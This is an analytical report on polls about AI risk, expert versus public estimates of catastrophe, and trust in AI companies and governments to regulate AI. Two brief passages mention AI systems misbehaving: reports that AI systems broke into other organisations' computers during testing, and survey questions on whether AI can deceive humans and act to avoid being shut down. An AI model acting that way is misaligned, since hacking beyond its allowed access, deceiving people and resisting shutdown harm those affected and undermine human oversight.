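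Changes in question wording can also distort trends. Pew found that people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But Roser notes that the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The shift is probably too large for the wording to explain all of it.

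### Agreement, question order and the word "extinction"

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) attributes acquiescence to people who have no opinion or find the question confusing. In a 2023 AIPI poll, 82% of voters agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to self-regulate. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) used a more balanced question and found that 66% distrusted AI companies to focus adequately on safety, 25% trusted them and 10% were unsure. Acquiescence may account for part of the 16-point gap, though the statements, years and populations also differed.

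Another problem with online panels is that some people rush through surveys for the reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test with 16 yes/no questions. In three opt-in samples, an average of 8% of adults answered yes to at least ten, compared with 1% to 2% in three probability samples. Many of the combinations they claimed are extremely rare, such as receiving three or four different government benefits at once.

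The effect of such people depends on how common the view is. If a share *b* of a sample agrees with everything, and a share *q* of the others sincerely holds a view, the poll will show

observed share = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*.

With *b* at 8%, a view that 3% of the others hold appears at about 11%, more than three times its real level, while a view that 80% hold appears at just under 82%. Such yes-saying could therefore make a small group of people who are certain of doom look much bigger, but it can't create the large majorities who distrust tech executives. The Argument found that 27% think extinction from AI is likely. If its sample had the same problem, the corrected figure would be about 21%.

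Question order matters most when an earlier question gives people a reason to answer a later one a certain way. Just before asking about SB 1047, Bold Decision told people that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs and $400 billion in investment within five years. It then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry, and 80% said very or somewhat important. The next question presented a law that might drive companies away, so supporting it meant going against the answer most people had just given. By contrast, when YouGov rearranged its questions on AI and extinction in April 2023, the result stayed at 46%, perhaps because the earlier questions had given people no new facts.

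Naming extinction in a question tends to reduce the share of people who say they are worried. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, far more people were concerned about harmful weapons than about the end of the human race. The gap is reasonable, since most catastrophes would leave survivors.

The word "catastrophic" did not raise support for regulation in AIPI's July poll on SB 1047. 67% of respondents supported requiring companies to test whether large models could cause "catastrophic harm", while 73% supported a more routine-sounding list of cybersecurity protections, testing and risk management. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap.

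### Do opt-in panels give the wrong answer?

Roser left out all polls from opt-in panels because they "can obviously lead to very biased results". His example is a December 2023 poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew repeated the question with its probability-based panel a few weeks later, and 3% agreed. In another Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

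For its largest comparison of survey samples, Pew surveyed 29,937 adults in the summer of 2021. It gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels, weighted all six the same way, and compared the results with 28 figures from high-quality government sources on matters such as smoking, benefits and voting. The opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average and the probability samples by 2.6.

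Weighting can't solve this completely. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that the usual adjustments make opt-in samples more representative but assume that people answer accurately. If young people are scarce in the sample, weighting can even add error, because the pollster will give extra weight to the careless answers of a 50-year-old who claims to be 22.

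The political scientist John Sides (2024) defended good opt-in panels in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*. He noted that the Holocaust poll came from YouGov, which he considers one of the better opt-in pollsters and uses in his own research. He argued that one bad result on a sensitive question about a small group doesn't discredit a whole method, and that opt-in polls had been more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. Turnout in that election was also an exception in Pew's own test. All three probability panels overestimated it by eight or nine points, while the opt-in samples were within three. People who agree to join a probability panel seem to be unusually likely to vote.

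Other opt-in firms may also do better than the three that Pew tested, which it did not name. Enns, Goranson and colleagues, of the polling company Verasight, asked their own panel Pew's questions and reported a smaller error than any of the three. They were evaluating their own company's panel, but a difference between vendors is plausible, since the three firms' average errors in Pew's test ranged from 5.0 to 6.4 points.

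No government statistic measures how many people fear AI, so polls on the question can't be checked directly. The next best test is to compare answers to similar questions across the two kinds of sample.

| Question | Opt-in panel | Random or voter-file sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a bill requiring AI safety tests | 78% (YouGov, US voters, September 2024) | 77% (David Binder Research, California voters, May 2024) | 1 point |
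| AI's effects on society will be negative | 46% (YouGov, spring 2026) | 40% (Pew, February 2026) | 6 points |
| Concern that AI could threaten human existence or survival | 76% (YouGov for AIPI, July 2023) | 73% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 3 points |

The first comparison is the closest in wording. David Binder Research used voter records to reach 800 people by phone, text and email, and YouGov used almost the same description of the bill with its online panel. Even the shares who strongly supported it were one point apart, at 55% and 54%. One poll covered California and the other the whole country, so the effects of sampling method and location may have cancelled out. In the second row, Pew specified the next 20 years. The third comparison is the loosest, because the polls were three years apart and AIPI surveyed only voters.

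These gaps are about the size to expect from Pew's benchmark study. Wording produces much bigger gaps, even within a single panel. The 76% in the table's last row came from YouGov's panel, but when YouGov asked members of the same panel in November 2023 about AI ending the human race, only 43% were concerned. The different months or AIPI's restriction to voters may explain a few points, but most of the 33-point gap must come from the questions and their answer options.

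Excluding opt-in polls would also remove much of the evidence on how opinion has changed. Our World in Data (2026) uses two recurring YouGov surveys to track attitudes to automation and machine intelligence, because few other sources go back far enough. A steady bias matters less when measuring change, since it affects each poll in a series about equally.

Opt-in polls are least reliable on small groups. In Pew's study, their average error was 11.2 percentage points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for both groups in the probability panels. If an opt-in poll shows that the share of people afraid of AI is ten points higher among young people than among everyone else, the difference may not be real.

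## How do the public's estimates compare with those of experts?

In September 2026, 63% of Americans in Politico's poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The two figures measure different things: 63% is the share of people who chose one of the poll's three most worrying answers, while 5% is the middle value of the probabilities the researchers gave. If every American had put the chance at exactly 5% and called that a moderate risk, the poll would have shown 100%, even though the public's median estimate would have matched the researchers'.

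Researchers' probability estimates can be turned into shares by counting the people above some threshold. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. On that assumption, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" results such as human extinction, 38% gave at least 10%, and one in ten gave at least 25%. Politico didn't define "moderate" as a probability in its answer options. The researchers of 2023 look much like the public of 2026 if "moderate" starts at around 5%, but far less worried if it starts at 25%.

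### What AI researchers said in 2023

Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. They contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those reached. Each respondent who estimated the chance of extinction saw one of three versions of the question. All three also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the estimates cover futures in which people survive but lose control of their fate.

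| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If ten researchers answered 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.4%, almost the same as the real result in the top row. If the highest answer rose from 75% to 95%, the mean would rise by two points and the median wouldn't change. A journalist who quotes 5% and one who quotes 16% may therefore be describing the same answers, and neither figure represents a consensus.

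The middle row of the table is odd because researchers gave higher numbers for losing control of AI than for AI advances ending humanity in any way. Loss of control is one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. Researchers may have committed the conjunction fallacy, as YouGov's respondents seem to have done with nuclear weapons.

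### When the public gives probabilities

Few surveys ask the public for a numerical estimate. Rethink Priorities found a median of 15% for extinction by 2100, three times the researchers' median. This gap is not strong evidence that the public is more pessimistic, because such estimates can change greatly with how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two different ways. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, a gap about as large as that between 5% and 1 in 15 million. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some rare events. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who means "very unlikely" may write 5.

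The same thing could affect researchers, though probably less. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so more reflection probably would not have lowered them sharply.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by putting identical questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers answers from May and June 2026, reports that the public put the chance at 35%, far below the experts' 62% and the superforecasters' 70%. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

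LEAP's experts also estimated the chance of a much larger catastrophe, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their estimates for an AI-related catastrophe of this size as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome from AI | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
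| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US public | Extinction | 2100 | 15% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment | Next 100 years | 5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | Over 10% of humanity dead | 2050 | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026 | US public | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 35% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |

The experts thought the smaller disaster was about 30 times as likely as the larger one. The public's estimate for an accident that might kill 50 people is only about twice its estimate for human extinction. Those two public estimates come from different samples, years and deadlines, so the exact ratio means little. But such a small gap suggests that people who rarely work with probabilities choose from a few familiar numbers whatever the event. If so, the public's 15% estimate for extinction is weak evidence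 that people expect it, and the LEAP result is weak evidence that they are complacent about accidents.

Expert estimates also depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP defines its larger catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths.

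The experts' estimates also depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow up to 2030, LEAP's median expert puts the chance of that larger catastrophe at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%.

### Excitement, concern and regulation

The public is clearly gloomier than experts about AI in general. In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults from its probability-based panel and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

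| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

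Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Participants had to live in the United States and confirm that their work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy, social science or ethics, so the experts include many people who don't build AI systems. Pew had no reliable figures for the make-up of the whole profession, so it didn't weight the answers, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

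Men seem to have been heavily over-represented among the experts compared with the general population. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's figure.

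The agreement between experts and the public on regulation is more surprising, because only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI, yet 56% worried more that the government would regulate it too little than too much. At least 41% of experts therefore worried more about lax regulation even though they were not more concerned than excited about AI.

Pew's results also cast some doubt on LEAP's public panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years, close to the 56% of experts in Pew's survey. But the public samples differed widely, with 42% of LEAP's expecting a positive effect and 17% of Pew's. Different answer options may explain part of this gap. LEAP's panel also draws largely on people who had been especially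 engaged in earlier research, and weighting may not correct for this. A more typical sample might well have put the chance of a harmful AI event above 35%.

### How much progress each side expects

People can disagree about the danger of AI because they expect it to have different capabilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the study surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

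Among both the public and experts, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Most of the disagreement between the two groups is therefore about how fast AI will improve.

The study measured expected capability, so these results don't show whether the staff thought AI more dangerous. Employees of one company, who have a financial interest in its success, also don't represent experts in general well. But LEAP's experts also expected faster progress than the public did. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, compared with 2037 for the public.

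### Does the public know too little, or do experts have too much at stake?

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

The public seems to know less than experts about where AI is heading. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This is a problem for the view that ignorance causes the public's fear, because correcting the public's error would mean expecting faster progress, and LEAP's experts thought faster progress made a catastrophe several times more likely.

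In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Learning about safety research may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship, and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied.

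People also gain knowledge of AI by using it, but the evidence on how use relates to worry is mixed. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic (2026), 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. The figure was 54% among people who used AI at work every day, but worry rose with education. Daily users may have learned that AI is less threatening than it sounds, or they may have jobs in which it helps them.

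The rival explanation is that experts underestimate the risk because of their ties to the technology. People who think AI is likely to end in disaster have a reason not to spend a career building it, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) names career selection as a possible downward bias in researchers' estimates. In Pew's surveys, 76% of experts also expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right about that, in which case part of the gap in enthusiasm reflects their different circumstances rather than an error by either group.

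Experts' views also vary with where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. A stake in the industry could influence experts' judgement, but people who trust companies may also be more willing to work for them.

Superforecasters are a useful check because most of them presumably don't earn their living from AI. In LEAP, more of them than of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country (69.8%), yet they also gave the highest chance of a deadly or very costly AI event. So people without a career in AI can be optimistic about it overall and still consider it dangerous. People with a large stake in AI can also give high estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes to Anthropic's Dario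 Amodei a 25% estimate of human extinction within a few decades, five times the researchers' median from 2023.

Expert surveys could be biased in the opposite direction, since researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to reply. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to prevent this and found no sign of a large effect, but 85% of the researchers they invited didn't respond, so they couldn't rule it out.

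Researchers may also have moved closer to the public since then. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But if the shift is real, career selection can't have fixed researchers' views, because people who chose this career before 2023 knew as well as anyone what they were joining.

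## Do people trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and whom do they trust instead?

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and most doubt that the companies will act responsibly. Neither view is quite the same as an opinion on self-regulation. Someone can dislike a company's leaders but think its engineers are the best people to write its safety rules, or admire the company and still want outsiders to check its safety. In AIPI's 2023 poll, 82% of voters agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to self-regulate, a statement that combines a judgement of the executives with a judgement of self-regulation. Later polls separate the two, but pollsters ask about companies' leaders and conduct much more often than about self-regulation.

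### Trust in leaders

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

Young adults gave similar answers about particular leaders. A poll by CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people about nine prominent figures in the industry (reported by Euronews, 2026). According to TechSpot, 26% trusted Sundar Pichai of Google and 24% trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, the chairman and chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI targeting systems to the Pentagon, were trusted by 21% and 19%. These figures span only seven points even though the companies do very different things, so respondents may have been judging the industry more than the individuals.

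Many people don't hold these opinions firmly. In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,048 adults positive and negative statements about American AI companies and asked which they agreed with (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement. In Quinnipiac's telephone poll, where an interviewer asked the question directly, about 2% gave no answer.

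Opinions of individual companies are weaker still. When Morning Consult asked whether people trusted each of nine leading AI brands "to do the right thing", an average of 58% had no opinion, rising to 73% for Anthropic. More adults trusted than distrusted the average brand (25% to 17%) and OpenAI (32% to 23%). Yet when Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the share who said "AI companies" could not be trusted was 14 points larger than the share who said they could. People may have answered more favorably about brands because the names reminded them of products they use rather than an industry they have read about.

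### Trust in how companies behave

The best recent evidence on conduct comes from Pew's probability-based panel. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was also 59% in 2024, but only because the parties had moved in opposite directions. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share with little or no confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.)

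Each year since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked people how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "a lot" or "some" rose gradually to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. The drop was much larger among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covers any business that uses AI, including a bank that screens loan applications with it, so it is only indirect evidence about trust in the companies that build AI.

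Morning Consult's tracking polls show a similar reversal. Average net trust in ten AI brands climbed to about 12 points in October 2025 and had fallen to 8.5 by April 2026. Pew would have missed such a rise and fall because it asked its question in 2024 and not again until early 2026. Together, the three series suggest that trust fell in 2026 from a recent high, rather than declining steadily since ChatGPT appeared.

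People attribute mixed motives to AI companies. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May and found that large majorities thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies were doing so to advance science and medicine, or to make everyday tasks simpler. Many respondents must therefore have thought that the companies wanted both to gain power and to do something useful.

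That suspicion extends to the rules that companies propose for themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults from 18 to 19 June, in which 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly designed to benefit the companies, for instance by favouring established firms, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% were unsure. Even if a company sincerely wants strict rules, then, few people will take its support as a sign that the rules are good.

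### Self-regulation as an arrangement

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters three questions, each a choice between leaving a task largely to AI companies and giving the government a bigger role.

| Left to the companies | Chose this | Led by the government | Chose this | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies develop and follow their own safety standards and evaluate themselves | 24% | The federal government sets standards and evaluates whether companies meet them | 62% | 14% |
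| Companies may let the government test their most advanced models before release | 22% | Companies must submit those models for government safety review | 65% | 14% |
| The government relies mostly on companies' own tests and steps in mainly after problems | 20% | A formal government review comes before wide release | 68% | 12% |

The wording of the first choice was reasonably fair. It included both the argument that companies "understand the technology best" and the argument that the risks could affect the public and national security. The order of the questions was less fair, because respondents had already answered five questions about government testing and review, the first of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. This order may well have widened the 38-point lead, though it is very unlikely to have produced all of it.

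A British poll found similar views. In August 2026, after reports that some AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov asked what rules should exist to prevent AI systems from going rogue. Only 24% favoured industry self-regulation and voluntary codes of conduct, while 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing. The published shares add up to well over 100%, so respondents could choose several answers. Some of the 24% presumably wanted voluntary codes in addition to laws, which would make the share who favoured self-regulation alone smaller. The news probably also made respondents harsher on AI companies than they would otherwise have been.

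The main evidence of public support for self-regulation comes from a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 53% thought companies should work together to create a shared set of rules, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to create them, though only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own. Again, people could choose more than one answer. An industry code that no outside body enforces is still self-regulation, so about half of Americans accept at least one form of it.

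They are less willing to let companies check their own work. In the same survey, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. AIPI's first option had companies both write the standards and judge compliance, so some voters who rejected it may have objected only to companies judging compliance.

### Distrust of AI companies or of big business?

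In August 2026, Dario Amodei explained the distrust by saying that Americans always suspect big technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over" (Common Dreams, 2026). If he is right, people would distrust these companies even without AI. The distrust could also come from AI itself and extend to anyone who uses it, or come from the AI companies' own conduct.

General suspicion is widespread enough that it could extend to AI companies. Gallup asks every June how much confidence people have in a list of institutions. The 2026 figures in the table come from the survey's topline results, Gallup (2026).

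| Institution | A great deal or quite a lot | Very little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 28% | 27% |
| The presidency | 27% | 55% |
| The US Supreme Court | 27% | 38% |
| Large technology companies | 20% | 41% |
| Big business | 17% | 48% |
| The criminal justice system | 17% | 41% |
| Congress | 9% | 54% |

People have slightly more confidence in large technology companies than in big business as a whole. They are not hostile to business in general, since 67% had confidence in small business, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, so a company's size seems to matter a great deal. What an industry is called matters too. Gallup's *Business and Industry Sector Ratings* puts the computer industry among the top-rated of 25 sectors and the federal government last.

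Confidence in large technology companies has fallen steadily since 2020, when it was 32%. The decline began before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain its start, but AI may have contributed to the latest part. The share of people with very little or no confidence in these companies rose from 32% in 2025 to 41% in 2026, and Gallup found no comparable increase for any other institution that year. But suspicion of big business has also grown over the longer term. In a December 2025 Gallup poll reported by Axios (2026), 40% of independents named big business as the top threat, up from 26% in 2016.

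Morning Consult's May survey allows a fairer comparison because it asked about the same behaviour from different companies. Respondents said whether each of 16 people or institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly.

| Who would use AI | Trust minus distrust |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
| Your employer | −6 |
| Banks and financial institutions | −7 |
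| Retailers and e-commerce companies | −11 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| Social media platforms | −23 |
| The federal government | −28 |

AI companies scored seven points lower than banks and only three points lower than retailers. With about 1,000 respondents, each score has a margin of error of up to six points, so the gap with retailers could easily be due to chance. Most of the distrust therefore seems to apply to any company that uses AI. YouGov found a similar pattern in Britain in December 2025, when no business sector had a positive net score for trust in its use of AI and only 18% of adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

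But the comparison is limited because banks and retailers use AI to detect fraud or recommend products, while AI companies build systems that some of their own founders call dangerous. Equal trust "to use AI responsibly" could mean that people had a harder task in mind for AI companies and still rated them the same. The question also covers businesses and AI together, so distrust of one can't be separated from distrust of the other.

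Morning Consult separately tracks distrust of about 3,200 brands among people who have heard of them, using a question that doesn't mention AI. It groups many of the brands into 198 categories. AI ranks tenth for distrust, but the differences near the top are small. On average, 25.5% of people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 25.4% for social media, 25.9% for prescription medicines and 25.8% for hard (alcoholic) seltzers. Tobacco is well ahead at 32.2%.

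In Britain, too, AI companies are unpopular, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling companies are far more so. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons view AI companies unfavourably. That share was probably lower in January 2025, when YouGov surveyed 5,697 British adults for *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025). If the published percentages follow the usual order, from most to least favourable with a neutral answer in the middle, 40% were unfavourable, 18% were favourable and 30% were neither.

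Some of the distrust is about particular companies. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in Google's Gemini rose by six points in Morning Consult's tracking, while net trust in Elon Musk's xAI fell by 5.5 points. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in the annual Axios Harris Poll. OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of one point in 2024. Anthropic's high rank contrasts with the 24% of young adults who trust its chief executive, but the two polls had different samples and questions, and most Americans have no opinion of the company.

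Trust has also been falling in institutions outside the technology industry. Semafor reported that in a global survey by the communications firm Edelman, trust in technology companies fell by three points going into 2026, and trust in education, healthcare and financial services also fell.

So general distrust of large companies and of AI could explain most of the results above, without any special hostility to AI companies. The strongest evidence of more specific distrust is that distrust of large technology companies rose nine points in a single year, but these companies include Amazon and Meta, whose reputations depend on many things besides AI.

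### Whom people trust instead

In a large online survey that YouGov carried out for Anthropic in November and December 2025, Americans trusted independent experts most to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Anthropic reports that 43% trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, and 19% state and local government. AI companies came last with 15%. Anthropic is unlikely to have biased that figure downward, since it is an AI company itself. But it has an interest in the result for independent experts, because it advocates mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models.

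Some people have no firm view, so the 15% does not mean that the other 85% distrust AI companies. The survey question also covers more than safety rules, because deciding how AI "is developed and used" includes deciding which products exist. A person could oppose giving AI companies that much power and still accept their safety tests.

Scientists also came first in a survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of uncontrolled AI. Bryson Gillette, which conducted the survey, asked who should decide whether and how to develop two kinds of advanced AI. "Expert-level" AI would work independently and match skilled human experts at many tasks, and "superhuman" AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. For both, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent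 scientific organisations. The technology companies developing the AI came fourth.

The word "scientific" probably accounts for much of the difference between this result and Anthropic's, in which international bodies did no better than the federal government. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* (2026), an international study, found that science and academia were among the most trusted institutions and global companies among the least trusted. The phrase "international body" might instead make someone think of diplomats. Also, no international scientific organisation currently has the power to decide which AI systems companies may build, so respondents were comparing a hypothetical regulator with real governments and companies, whose failures they have had time to see.

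The ranking varied with people's scores on the pollster's measure of AI knowledge. People with low scores, 15% of the sample, put technology companies first for both kinds of AI. People with high scores put international and independent scientific organisations first and second. The score partly measured awareness of AI's dangers, because it was based on questions about what AI can already do, including whether it can deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down. People who knew about those abilities had an extra reason to distrust the companies developing them, so the difference may not reflect knowledge of AI in general. People who used AI often or worked in the technology industry were more open to a role for companies, much like those with low scores.

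One in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The more popular choices included AI researchers at universities and non-profit organisations, international bodies, and independent technology journalists.

When asked to choose between the government and AI companies, more people choose the government, but many choose neither. In June 2026, Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the two disagree about safety. The government was chosen by 49% and the companies by 16%, while 35% were not sure. Verasight also asked about a particular dispute, and whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe. More than half (56%) said they weren't familiar enough with the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Among those who chose one of the two, 68% chose the government and 32% chose Anthropic.

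The 56% figure is more interesting. Judging a model's safety requires technical knowledge, and people may reasonably be unsure who has more of it. Fewer people abstained on the general principle of who should have the last word.

### Doubts about the government

Although the government came out ahead in that comparison, most Americans doubt its ability to regulate AI. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, while 59% doubted the companies. At least 26% of adults must have doubted both, because the two shares add up to 126%.

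Other polls found similar doubts about government regulation. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,005 registered voters in January and found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. In CBS News's May survey, two-thirds of adults thought government policy would certainly or probably fail to make sure people used AI appropriately.

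The totals stayed stable, but the parties switched places. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans were doubtful, compared with 54% of Democrats. By February 2026, with President Trump in office, 74% of Democrats were doubtful, compared with 61% of Republicans. The 20-point rise among Democrats is too large and too well timed to be about regulation in general, and many people evidently take "the US government" to mean whoever is running it. In the Fox News poll, the few groups with majority confidence included supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, at 57%, and Republican men, at 55%.

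Party loyalty affects how many people doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, but a majority in both parties had doubts in both years. Most Republicans still doubt it even with their own president in office, and 54% of Democrats doubted it under Biden.

### How people can distrust the government and still want regulation

In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. So at least 51% wanted government involvement but didn't say they trusted the federal government. Some of them may have trusted their state or local government, but at least 32% of the sample wanted government involvement and trusted no level of government, even if nobody trusted more than one level.

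One explanation is that many people doubt the government because they think it is doing too little. Pew asked about confidence that the government can regulate AI *effectively*, and a person who wants strict rules but expects weak ones would answer no. A schoolteacher in Utah told the Associated Press she was frustrated that the president opposed regulation and was letting companies "do whatever they want" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The poll in that article found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so nearly half of adults, at a minimum, held both views.

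If doubt about the government turned people against regulation, Democrats should now support regulation less than Republicans do, so comparing the parties gives a rough test.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, February 2026) | 74% | 61% |
| Want the government involved in AI (Anthropic, late 2025) | 79% | 68% |
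| Prefer government-led to company-led safety standards (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 67% | 61% |

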